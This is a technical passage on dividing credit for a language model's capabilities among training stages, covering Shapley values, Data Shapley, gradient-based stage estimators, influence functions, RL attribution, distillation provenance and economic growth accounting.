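Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms, and the case for his value rests on them.

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the whole gain, here 50 points.
- **Null player:** a stage that adds nothing to any combination of the others gets nothing. A stage that is useless alone but helps after another stage still earns credit.
- **Symmetry:** two stages that add equally to every combination of the others get equal credit. Cost doesn't matter, so a million-dollar purchase of teacher data earns no more than a free data set with the same effect.
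- **Additivity:** if the score is the sum of two benchmark scores, a stage's credit is the sum of its credits on each. An analyst can therefore add up points across benchmarks, though not percentages.

Efficiency is the most debatable of these axioms for training stages. Removal effects satisfy the other three and fail only efficiency, because they sum to 45 instead of 50. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that dropping efficiency leaves a family of rules, called semivalues, which differ in how much weight they give to small and large subsets. One of them, the Banzhaf value, weights all subsets equally. It gives RL 15.5 points, the same as the average effect from the full factorial design, and the three stages' values sum to 54.5.

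Efficiency is natural when partners divide a sum of money, since they can't pay out more than they earned, but capability isn't divided that way. For R1-Zero, the removal effects of pretraining and RL were 100% and 80% of the gain, and both figures can be useful even though they sum to more than 100%. Shares need to sum to 100% only if someone has to hand out a fixed amount of credit.

An analyst with only one table of scores can rely on the Shapley axioms without assuming that they hold for every possible game. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms still single out the Shapley value when they apply only to the given game and to the games that its subgames generate.

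### Interactions in equal parts

Another way to get the same numbers is to give each stage the gain it makes alone and divide each interaction equally among the stages involved.

| | W | T | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain alone | 10 | 25 | 2 |
| Half of W with T (−5) | −2.5 | −2.5 | |
| Half of W with R (+18) | 9 | | 9 |
| Half of T with R (+18) | | 9 | 9 |
| A third of the three-way term (−18) | −6 | −6 | −6 |
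| Shapley value | 10.5 | 25.5 | 14 |

The two methods agree because an interaction appears in the score only when the last of its stages is added. In a random order, each of those stages is equally likely to be last, so on average each gets an equal share of the interaction.

Interactions account for 12 of RL's 14 points. The table shows that RL and the data sources add more together than separately. Giving RL half of the extra gain follows from the symmetry axiom, and no experiment could show that this split is correct.

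Shapley values also don't show how the stages interact. Suppose another laboratory's stages always added 10.5, 25.5 and 14 points, whatever else was in the recipe. Its shares would be identical to the first laboratory's, but removing the teacher would always lower its score by 25.5 points. In the first laboratory, the drop is 20 or 43 points, depending on whether the recipe includes curated web data. *shapiq* (2024), which describes a software package for such calculations, makes the same criticism and offers indices that also assign credit to groups of players. For training stages, publishing the combination table is simpler.

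Complete tables from real language-model training are rare. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) has one for three small numerical fixes to RL. Many RL systems use one program to generate the model's attempts and another to recompute their probabilities for training. The two programs round intermediate numbers at different points, so they get slightly different probabilities, which can make training collapse. Each fix aligns the rounding in one place: the path that encodes token positions (RoPE), an activation function (SwiGLU) or a normalisation step (RMSNorm). The paper reports the remaining difference in probabilities for all eight combinations of fixes.

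For a Qwen3 base model with 8 billion weights, the three fixes together cut the disagreement from 3.76 to 3.29, in units of one ten-thousandth. The Shapley shares of that cut were 76.9% for RoPE, 37.4% for RMSNorm and −14.3% for SwiGLU. The SwiGLU fix is still worth keeping despite its negative share, because dropping it would raise the disagreement from 3.29 to 3.60 and undo two-thirds of the improvement. Its share is negative mainly because applying it alone raises the disagreement from 3.76 to 4.17.

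The shares also depend on what the analyst measures. When Ke and colleagues ran RL on four models, the RoPE fix alone prevented the collapse in all of them, even though it had reduced the disagreement by only 3.4% in one.

### When RL has to come last

Each order in the table is the order in which an analyst adds stages to the recipe, which can differ from the order of training. All eight models could have trained in the sequence W, T, R, skipping any absent stage. "R first" refers only to the model that went from the baseline straight to RL. An average over all orders can look meaningless because developers don't train in random orders, but part of that objection comes from confusing these two kinds of order.

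The objection is stronger when some subsets of stages can't be scored. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five training paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then RL, and all three stages with either DPO or RL last. Every path starts with SFT because SFT teaches the model to answer with an option number, which the later stages and the test both require. DPO alone therefore has no score. The full set of stages has two scores, one for each order of DPO and RL, but the Shapley formula requires exactly one score per subset. *ShapleyPipe* (2025), which studies data-preparation pipelines, accounts for order by giving each operation a separate credit for each position it can occupy.

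If some orders are impossible, the analyst can average over the rest. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this version to a 1992 proposal by Faigle and Kern. If RL must come last, only the orders W, T, R and T, W, R remain, and the credits are 7.5 for W, 22.5 for T and 20 for R. RL's share rises from 28% to 40%, the same as its removal effect.

This is because RL always comes last, so it is now credited with the whole of every interaction it takes part in. The symmetry axiom no longer holds. According to *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019), Faigle and Kern replaced it with an axiom that divides a joint gain according to each player's "hierarchical strength", the proportion of allowed orders in which that player comes last in the group. In the pairing of RL and W, RL's strength is 1 and W's is 0.

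This rule penalizes early stages. Pretraining always comes first, so it gets credit only for the score it reaches by itself, and RL gets all of the gain that depends on both. If the whole sequence is fixed as W, T, R, only one order is left, and the split is 10, 20 and 20, which are the score differences between successive checkpoints.

It is also not always clear whether one stage must come before another. SFT usually precedes RL, but *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also tried RL directly on pretraining checkpoints. RL after SFT raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32, while RL without SFT raised both. An analyst who assumed that RL needs SFT would have excluded a pipeline that worked.

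A compromise is to give some orders more weight than others. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) does this for the inputs of a predictive model and keeps every axiom except symmetry. In the example, let p be the total weight on the two orders that put RL last, and divide the remaining weight equally among the other four. RL averages 20 points when it comes last and 11 in the other orders, so

$$\phi_R(p) = 20p + 11(1-p) = 11 + 9p$$

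Equal weights (p = 1/3) give RL 14 points, and p = 0.8 gives it 18.2. Lee, Liu and colleagues recommend varying the weights this way to test how much credit depends on them. Without a sound basis for choosing p, we could say only that RL's credit lies between 11 and 20 points.

Valuations of real systems can be just as sensitive. In *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) valued a group of language models using users' preferences between them, and different priority settings gave substantially different values. Even under the same constraint, two methods can split a gain differently, as they do for a three-player game in *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017).

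### Dividing a stage in two

Suppose that stages A and B add nothing separately but 30 points together. Each gets a Shapley value of 15 points. Now suppose that the developer describes the same training run with A split into two stages, both necessary for the gain. Each of the three stages then gets 10 points, so A's total rises to 20.

Burnat and Davidson use this example in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) to warn that a seller in a market for training data could collect more by splitting a data set between two accounts. With k accounts, A's total would be 30k/(k+1) points, or about 27 of the 30 with ten accounts. Burnat and Davidson proved that no payment rule can both follow the Shapley value exactly for whatever sellers appear and prevent sellers from gaining this way.

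Language model developers have no such motive to split stages, but they draw the boundaries in different places. Another team might have reported the seven stages after SFT in *Rufus-Air* as one or two.

Splitting can also reduce a stage's credit. As a single data stage, W and T get 39 points and RL gets 11. As separate stages, they get 36 in total and RL gets 14. Either data source can make RL effective, so each reduces the other's share of the joint gain. By contrast, *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that in games with diminishing returns, a player never loses by entering the same data twice under two names.

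The Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, protects the other stages' shares from such changes. The analyst first groups related stages into blocks, then averages only over orders that keep each block together. The two halves of A would form one block and together get 15 points, as before.

The analyst still has to choose the blocks, and the choice changes the result. If W and T form a block, the allowed orders are W, T, R; T, W, R; R, W, T; and R, T, W. RL then gets 11 points, or 22% of the gain. If T and R form a block called post-training, RL gets 15.5 points, or 31%. The analyst should probably choose the blocks before seeing any scores.

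Another remedy avoids blocks. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) compute a value for every data point and credit each group with the sum of its members' values. Regrouping the other data then can't change a group's total. They proved that no other rule has this property and also satisfies versions of Shapley's four axioms. The method suits data sets much better than training stages, because in RL the model writes most of its own training data, and that data would be different if an earlier stage were missing.

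### Pipelines that nobody would build

In the example, a third of RL's credit depends on comparing the baseline model with one that went straight from the baseline to RL, which no sensible developer would release. How that model is trained affects every stage's credit. If a longer RL run had given it 34 points instead of 22, RL's Shapley value would have risen from 14 to 18, or 36% of the gain. W and T would each have lost 2 points, even though the full recipe and its score would have stayed the same.

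Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, found the same weakness in valuations of data points. In a regression with 100 variables and 1,000 records, for example, the ordinary method has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records, but calculating the Shapley value still requires a score for every subset that small. The analyst could switch to a method that works on small samples or treat those subsets as worthless. Both choices are defensible, and they can lead to very different values. Diehl and Wilson also showed that a dishonest analyst can, with little computation, search the defensible options for one that favours a chosen group.

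Researchers have had a similar argument about using Shapley values to explain a model's individual predictions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cautions against this use except in narrow settings with a clear interpretation. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes misleading results partly to averaging over sets of features that should have been excluded.

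The unused pipelines are informative. The model with RL alone scored 22, which is how we know that RL depends on the data stages. Unlike a prediction with half its inputs missing, it is also a model that someone can train and test. That justifies training it, but it doesn't make the average a good basis for decisions. The average credits RL with 14 points, while the developer would lose 20 by dropping RL and would have gained 2 by starting with it.

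The same applies to teacher data in the distillation dispute. If this table described a Chinese laboratory's model, someone could correctly credit distillation with 51% of the gain over the baseline. But cutting off the teacher would remove only 40% of that gain, and less if the laboratory found a substitute.

### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the Shapley value to training data and called the method Data Shapley. The players are individual data points or whole data sources, and v(S) is the test performance of a model trained only on S.

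They mainly compared Data Shapley with leave-one-out, which measures the effect of removing a single point. Leave-one-out tends to miss useful data that has a near-copy elsewhere, since the copy makes up for the loss. In one experiment, they gave some training examples wrong labels and then checked the examples from the lowest value upwards. Data Shapley found the errors with the fewest checks for all three types of model. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for one type and about as well as random checking for the other two.

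Ghorbani and Zou also valued whole data sources, using medical records from 22 British health centres. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the whole population, but in Nottingham the people who developed the disease did not differ significantly in age from those who didn't. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this atypical pattern made Nottingham's data harmful.

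The exact calculation requires a new model for every subset, and a thousand data points have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders of the points. They add the points in each order one by one, retraining each time and recording how much the score changes. A point's average change over many orders is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. They also stop an order early once the score is within noise of the full data set's score, and count the remaining points as adding nothing. This still takes a great many training runs, and their experiments used small models or retrained only the last layer of a larger one. Later methods estimate the values within one training run.

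Sampling saves less when the players are training stages. Ten stages have 1,024 subsets, and fifty random orders would need up to about 450 models. If a stage's gain varied between orders as much as T's does in the example, its value would still have a standard error of about 1.1 points with fifty orders. Stopping early would also save little where a late stage such as RL still adds a lot.

For one kind of training, the cost can fall much further. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, valued nine sources of preference data, the answer pairs that DPO trains on. The exact method would have needed 511 training runs, and theirs needed nine. It covers DPO and similar methods, which train a model by changing the probability of an answer relative to a reference model. If each run reaches the exact optimum,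 each source changes the log-probability of an answer by a fixed amount, apart from a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. The amount doesn't depend on which sources came before. For any subset S,

$$\log P_S(y \mid x) = \log P_0(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in S}\big[\log P_i(y \mid x) - \log P_0(y \mid x)\big] + c(x)$$

where P₀ is the starting model, P_i is the model trained on source i alone and c(x) is the constant. If an answer has a log-probability of −10 in the starting model, −8 after source 1 and −9 after source 2, the two sources together give it −7 plus the constant.

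Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, so the team also trained some of the combinations in several orders. Changing the order and using the formula instead of real training each caused differences at most twice as large as those between repeated runs. This is good support for using the formula with preference data. It can't replace ablations of whole stages, because it assumes that no source changes another's effect, and RL's effect depends heavily on the data that came before it.

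### When the values choose badly

Data Shapley can be used to keep the most valuable data and discard the rest, but studies disagree about whether this beats choosing at random. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, explain why with two imaginary cases. In the first, three clients each hold a different third of the useful data. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both hold the same two-thirds, and client 3 holds the remaining third. Every client's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases, but the choice of which two clients to keep matters only in the second, where clients 1 and 3 cover all the useful data and clients 1 and 2 cover only two-thirds.

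With n players, the non-empty subsets have 2ⁿ − 1 scores but there are only n Shapley values, so many different tables of scores give the same Shapley values. Wang and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the scores, no method that uses only the Shapley values can reliably do better than guessing which of two subsets is better.

The values do work under some conditions, such as when the data is a mixture of good and bad points and replacing a bad point with a good one never lowers the score. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, subsets that Data Shapley chose from clean data did about as well as random ones. When many labels were wrong, its subsets came close to or beat the best subset found by random search.

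Another sufficient condition is that each player has a fixed weight and the score rises with the total weight of the players present. The example's training stages fail this condition. W scores higher than R when each is used alone, 30 to 22, but R scores higher when T is added, 65 to 50, and no fixed weights can produce both results. Suppose the laboratory has lost its teacher and can run only one more stage. Ranking by Shapley value would favour RL, with 14 points against 10.5, but RL would raise the model's score to 22, while curated web data would raise it to 30.

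Tian and colleagues attribute the failures to scores that average over different kinds of test question. Two data points can have the same value whether they help with the same questions or different ones, so choosing the points with the highest values can produce a set of near-duplicates. They instead compute Shapley values separately for each test question or group of similar questions, then choose data with a formula that gives less and less weight to further help on the same question. This improved selection substantially in their experiments. An analyst of training stages could likewise report separate credits for mathematics, coding and factual recall, but the choice of the next stage would still depend on which stages the model already has.

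## Estimating a stage's effect without retraining

Each cell of a combination table requires a training run, and for an early stage that run takes nearly as much compute as the original. Several methods instead use records of the original run to estimate what a retrained model would have scored. They rely on the gradient of a test score, which lists how fast the score changes as each weight changes. For a small change in the weights, multiplying each entry by the change in that weight and adding the products predicts the change in the score.

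The analyst therefore needs to know how the final weights would have differed if some training step had not happened. Right after the step, the difference is the update itself, which the developer can log. From then on, the real model and the imagined one train on the same data from slightly different weights, so their updates differ slightly too. If δ_k is the difference in weights before step k, plain gradient descent gives

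$$\delta_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta_k H_k)\,\delta_k$$

Here η_k is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and I is the identity matrix. H_k is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how fast the gradient changes as the weights change.

For a model with one weight, these quantities are single numbers. Suppose the skipped step moved the weight by 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and H is 2. Each later step multiplies the difference by 0.8, so after ten steps later training has overwritten most of it and only 0.054 is left. If the test score rises by 4 points per unit of weight, the skipped step contributed about 0.2 points. If H were −2, each step would multiply the difference by 1.2, and after ten steps it would have grown to 3.1. A straight-line prediction over that distance is probably useless.

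### From one step to a whole stage

Zhang and colleagues, the team that wrote *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, built an estimator for whole stages on this idea. It covers gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, which updates a velocity v along with the weights θ:

$$v_{k+1} = \mu v_k + G_k + \lambda\theta_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k v_{k+1}$$

G_k is the gradient on step k's data, μ sets how much of the old velocity carries over, and λ sets how strongly weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. In the counterfactual run, a skipped step leaves both θ and v unchanged, and all the other steps happen as before.

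Skipping step t alone creates an initial difference that the log gives exactly:

$$w_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t \\ v_{t+1}-v_t \end{pmatrix}$$

Each later step k multiplies this difference by a propagator matrix, which does for weights and velocity together what I − ηH did for the weights alone:

$$M_k = \begin{pmatrix} I-\eta_k(H_k+\lambda I) & -\eta_k\mu I \\ H_k+\lambda I & \mu I \end{pmatrix}$$

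Multiplying w by all the propagators up to the final step K gives the estimated difference at the end of training. Call its weight part E_t. If γ(x, θ) is the model's log-probability of the right answer to test item x, the estimated effect of a stage S is a dot product summed over its steps:

$$\hat\tau_S = \sum_{t\in S} \nabla_\theta\gamma(x,\theta_K)^{\top} E_t$$

A positive value means the stage made the right answer more likely. E_t takes the most computation, but it doesn't depend on the test item, so an analyst can compute it once and reuse it for any number of items with little extra computation per item.

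Because the method sums over steps, its estimate for two stages together always equals the sum of their separate estimates, so the estimated interaction effect is always zero. In the invented combination table, dropping W, T and R one at a time lowers the score by 5, 20 and 20 points, while dropping all three lowers it by 50. Even if the method got each removal effect exactly right, it would estimate a combined drop of 45. It does capture one way in which stages affect each other, since the Hessians come from the real run and so reflect how later training overwrote earlier updates.

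Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on the error:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,D_S^2\,L_\gamma\,\exp(2n\eta\Lambda)$$

The error is the gap between the true and estimated effects. D_S adds up the sizes of the stage's updates, and doubling those sizes quadruples the bound. Here n is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, η is the largest learning rate, and Λ measures how strongly training amplifies small differences. L_γ combines constants related to curvature and also grows with the number of remaining steps. If ηΛ is 0.001, the exponential factor is about 7 for a stage that starts 1,000 steps before the end of training and about 22,000 for one that starts 5,000 steps before.

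Actual errors can be far below this bound, but the effects of early stages are the hardest to estimate when training is unstable. Pretraining is the hardest because it comes first and makes most of the changes to the weights.

### Agreement with real retraining

The team checked the estimator by retraining small models with one stage skipped. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the first stage used upright images, the second used images rotated by 45 degrees, and the third used images rotated by 90 degrees. The other tasks were detecting blond hair in celebrity photographs (CelebA), toxic language in online comments (CivilComments) and enlarged hearts in chest X-rays from three countries. The figures are correlations between the estimated and actual effects.

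| Task | Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small network | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | Gemma 3 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| X-ray | DenseNet-121 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Later stages are easier to estimate on CelebA, consistent with the error bound, but on the X-ray data the last stage has the lowest correlation.

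These correlations are computed across test items within one stage. A high value shows that the estimator identified the items the stage helped most, but it doesn't show whether the estimator ranks the three stages correctly, and it would be just as high if every estimate were ten times too large. Dividing credit among the stages requires estimates of the right size, so a sensible check would be to compare the average estimate with the average actual change for each stage.

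The stages in these tests were also much more alike than pretraining and RL. In CivilComments, they were three rounds of fine-tuning, one each on comments that mentioned a religious, a racial and a gender identity. No test skipped pretraining or included RL.

In another experiment, closer to how an auditor would use the method, the team split the training of a toxicity classifier into ten stages. They scored each stage for how much it taught the model to detect religious terms, which shouldn't matter for toxicity. Retraining without the three highest-scoring stages weakened the model's association between religious terms and toxicity, and retraining without the two stages with negative scores strengthened it. So the scores were good enough to choose which stages to drop.

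The main obstacle to using the estimator on a large language model is the amount of computation it requires. For a model with p weights, the propagator has 2p rows and 2p columns, which for Instella-MoE's 16 billion weights means about 10²¹ entries. The team avoids a matrix this large by treating each layer separately or by tracking only a small set of added weights. In its largest timing test, on a version of the open model Pythia with 410 million weights, the team trained only 788,000 weights. Training on 8,000 comments took 979 seconds, or 1,049 with logging, and the attribution took another 1,497 seconds.

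Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a first-order approximation may be too crude where higher-order effects matter, and that the method needs a full record of the training trajectory and optimiser states. They call the method's use on large-scale models an open question.

### Adding up the scores of single examples

Older methods score individual training examples, and an analyst can try to add up the scores of all the examples in a stage. The meaning of the total depends on the method.

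| Method | Estimate for one example | What the analyst needs | Total over a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Change in test loss if training had converged without it | Final weights and all the training data | No clear stage effect, because timing plays no part |
| DVEmb | Change in final test loss if one step had left it out | Compressed gradients of every example at every step | An approximate removal effect |
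| In-run Data Shapley | Its share of the fall in test loss at each step that used it | Test items chosen before training, or saved checkpoints | The fall in loss between two checkpoints |

An influence function combines the gradients of a test item and a training example z at the final weights:

$$F(z) = \nabla\ell(\theta,x)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta,z)$$

The step-by-step propagation converges to the inverse Hessian as the number of training steps goes to infinity. In the one-weight example, removing z from every step produces differences that add up to 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.5, which is 1/H. The inverse Hessian works when a model trains on the same data until it converges, but language models usually see each pretraining document only once. It also gives two identical documents the same influence score, even if the model saw one on the first day of training and the other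 on the last.

Adding up influence scores can also mislead. Coalson and colleagues traced toxic output to a 160-million-weight model's training documents (described in Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*). Dropping the top-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalising particular tokens during training worked much better, because the harmful signal was in short passages rather than whole documents.

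Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, introduced data value embedding (DVEmb), which keeps the timing. For an example z that the model saw at step s of T,

$$\text{DVEmb}(z) = \eta_s\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\right]\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z)$$

and the dot product with a test item's gradient estimates how much the final loss would rise without z. This is the same propagation as in the stage estimator, without momentum or weight decay. When Zhang and colleagues added up DVEmb scores over whole stages, the results were almost as good as their own on MNIST, but on the last CelebA stage the correlation was 0.42 instead of 0.84.

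The team ran DVEmb on Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large open text corpus. The compressed logs took 171 gigabytes. Influence on the final model was very high for data at the start of training, low through a long middle period, and then rose steadily towards the end. Late examples have more influence partly because fewer similar examples follow them and make them redundant. A mid-training stage that repeats the subject matter of pretraining would therefore lower pretraining's measured influence on that subject. The team checked DVEmb against retraining only on a small image classifier.

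Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid the repeated retraining of ordinary Data Shapley by treating each training step as a separate game. To first order, an example's credit for a step is

$$\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,x)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)$$

A training example's credit is how far its share of the update lowered the loss on a test item. To a first-order approximation, the examples in a batch don't interact, so their credit doesn't depend on the order in which they are added. Calculating the credit adds almost no time to ordinary training. In a run of GPT-2 small on the Pile, with a mathematical text as the test item, ArXiv papers received a share of the credit far larger than their share of the corpus. General web pages had positive credit for the first few iterations, then negative credit, and finally almost none.

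Adding up these credits over all the examples and steps of a stage gives approximately the loss before the stage minus the loss after it, which is the checkpoint difference. This happens for the same reason that the last column of the ablation section's table adds up to the total. Even though every step uses Shapley's rule, an SFT stage gets credit for the fall in loss during SFT but none for making later RL possible.

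### The optimiser changes the answer

DVEmb and in-run Data Shapley both assume plain gradient descent, but almost all language model training uses Adam or AdamW, which rescale the update to each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that credits from the gradient descent formula had a correlation of only about 0.11 with examples' true contributions under Adam. The paper derived a version for Adam whose credits agreed almost perfectly with directly measured contributions, and training with it ran at about 95% of normal speed.

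For methods that carry a difference forward to the end of training, matching the formula to the optimiser reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared estimates with retraining for models up to the size of Llama 3.2-1B. When they fine-tuned that model, matching the formula to the optimiser raised the rank correlation from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest. The remaining error came mostly from the straight-line approximation, and it grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left, as the bound of Zhang and colleagues would suggest. The correlations that Zhang and colleagues reported don't include any optimiser error, because their formula matched the optimiser they trained with.

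### When the model writes its own training data

Reinforcement learning adds a further complication, because a model that had skipped a step would have written different attempts afterwards. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, carry both effects forward. One matrix, A, plays the role of I − ηH and passes on the difference in weights. Another, B, accounts for the changed attempts:

$$\delta^{(j)} = A^{(j)}\delta^{(j-1)} + B^{(j)}\delta^{(0)}$$

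Here j counts the updates within a round of RL, and δ⁽⁰⁾ is the difference at the start of the round, when the model writes its attempts. The method works for PPO, a common RL algorithm.

The team tested it on two simulated walking robots by removing subsets of the training data and retraining for two rounds. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other. These correlations are weak, but a simpler method that only compares gradients scored 0.06 and 0.14. Leaving out B made practically no difference. The estimates were still useful for filtering. Removing the worst-scoring samples let training reach the same performance with 43% fewer attempts on average. In a test on GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, filtering reduced toxic output more than three times as fast. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) filters RL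 attempts in a similar way, using a method called I-PPO.

The small effect of B over two rounds probably wouldn't carry over to a missing stage. In the example from *What Broke & Why*, the RL stage would have seen almost no rewards without the short round of SFT before it. A linear estimate starts from the run with SFT, where rewards were plentiful, so it can't predict that drop.

Attribution within RL can also seem much more accurate than it is. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B by rewarding the model early in RL for answering one nonsense word with another. In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without the rewarded attempts made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing a random set had no effect, so the rewarded attempts did contribute to the behaviour.

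About 40% of the attempts that the best gradient methods ranked highest were rewarded ones, against 9% by chance. But ranking attempts by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did about as well on two of three random seeds. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned something, and among attempts from those steps, no method did noticeably better than a random ranking.

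### Which sentences came from the teacher

Analysts can investigate where a distilled model's answers come from without looking at its training run. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) have a distilled model answer test questions, then feed each answer to three models: the distilled model, its teacher and the student before distillation. For each model, they score every sentence by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so a three-token sentence with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 would score about 0.45.

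Write p_T, p_S and p_D for the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled model give a sentence. The team sorts sentences in this order, with α and β as thresholds:

- **Shared:** all three probabilities are within α of each other.
- **Teacher:** p_T exceeds p_S by more than β.
- **Student:** p_S exceeds p_T by more than β.
- **Boosted:** p_T and p_S are close, but p_D differs from them, usually because it is higher.

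With β at 0.1, a sentence counts as a teacher sentence if, for example, the teacher gives it 0.8, the original student 0.3 and the distilled model 0.85. With figures of 0.42, 0.4 and 0.8, it would count as boosted, meaning that distillation strengthened something the student could already do.

The team applied this to three open distilled models on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average, and teacher sentences were most common near the start of an answer, where the model analyses the question and plans. In the two models distilled from DeepSeek's (7 and 8 billion weights), correct answers had a higher proportion of teacher sentences and a lower proportion of boosted sentences than wrong ones. In the third, LIMO-v2, which learned from only 800 examples, boosted sentences were more common in correct answers, at least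 in the later parts.

Liu, Yan and colleagues write that teacher sentences "correlate with and plausibly explain" the distilled models' performance. The evidence supports little more than that. Easy questions may produce both more teacher-like sentences and more correct answers, in which case the sentences needn't have caused the success. A single sentence can also decide whether an answer is right, so the proportion of teacher sentences doesn't measure how much of the score is due to the teacher.

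The method labels sentences by comparing probabilities, so it can attribute a sentence to the teacher even if the student didn't learn it from that teacher. A copy of the student trained by RL alone might also write sentences to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the original student does, and the method would label those as teacher sentences too. Running the method on such a copy would show how many sentences get this label without any teacher, and only the excess over that number could be evidence of distillation. The method also needs the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote, so it can't be used with a closed teacher whose interface returns only its own text.

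The team did run one experiment that changes the training data. They took several answers from the same teacher to each question and trained on the one with the most teacher sentences. This raised average scores on four mathematics benchmarks by 1.7 to 2.5 points over choosing at random. In one setting, choosing at random gave 56.2, choosing the longest answer gave 57.9 and counting teacher sentences gave 58.7, so length may account for much of the gain. The experiment also only compares ways of choosing among one teacher's answers, and doesn't measure what the student would lose without the teacher.

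### Comparing pretraining with reinforcement learning

Of these methods, only the stage estimator and summed DVEmb scores are meant to estimate the effect of removing a whole stage, in units that can be compared across stages. Influence functions, the RL filters and sentence provenance are better suited to ranking material within a stage. In-run Data Shapley scores can be summed over any stage, but the sum is a difference between checkpoints, which can be computed without an attribution method.

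Even the stage estimator is unlikely to give a meaningful split between pretraining and RL. It assumes small changes to the weights, and skipping pretraining would be a very large one. It also assumes that the effects of the stages add up, but these two depend heavily on each other. Without pretraining, for example, RL would have had no successes to reinforce. The estimator's usual target, the log-probability of a reference answer, is also a poor measure of RL's effect, because RL may teach a model to reach the right result in words that no reference answer contains.

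*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick the attribution method whose results support a claim about data's influence and ignore the others. In a dispute over how much of a rival model's capability came from distillation, an analyst should state which method they will use before seeing the scores.

The estimates are most reliable for short, late stages, where retraining also takes the least compute. They save the most compute when a developer has many small questions about such a stage, such as which of the hundred sources in an SFT set helped. Leaving out each source in turn would take a hundred training runs, while one logged run gives a hundred estimates. Checking the estimates still requires some retraining, which can take a lot of compute. The check in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how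 language models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours. But retraining without five or ten of the sources, one at a time, would show whether the estimates have the right size and order.

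## Growth accounting and the unexplained residual

Attribution methods need records from inside a training run, and ablations need a second run. Neither is much help in explaining why one generation of models is better than the last. Hundreds of changes separate GPT-3 from GPT-4.5, and nobody has trained a model for every combination of them. Economists have the same difficulty explaining a country's growth, because they can't rerun its history without electricity. They use growth accounting, which estimates how much of the growth in output the measured inputs can explain and subtracts that from the total to leave an unexplained residual.

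### Solow's identity

The method starts from a production function, a formula for what an economy can make from its inputs. In *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957), the economist Robert Solow used

$$Y = A\,F(K,L)$$

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is hours of work, and A is the level of technology. Taking logarithms gives ln Y = ln A + ln F(K, L), and differentiating with respect to time gives

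$$g_Y = g_A + \varepsilon_K\,g_K + \varepsilon_L\,g_L, \qquad \varepsilon_K = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial K}\cdot\frac{K}{Y}$$

Each g is a growth rate. The weight ε_K is an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, and ε_L is the corresponding elasticity for labour. Statisticians can measure everything here except A and the elasticities.

Solow took the elasticities from prices. In a competitive market, firms rent machines until the last one adds only as much as it costs to rent, so ∂Y/∂K equals the rental price and ε_K equals capital's share of national income. If doubling both inputs also doubles output, the two elasticities add to 1, so labour's is 1 − ε_K. Suppose output grows by 4%, capital by 3% and hours by 1.5%, and capital's share is a third. Capital and labour then account for 1 point of growth each, and the residual is 2 points.

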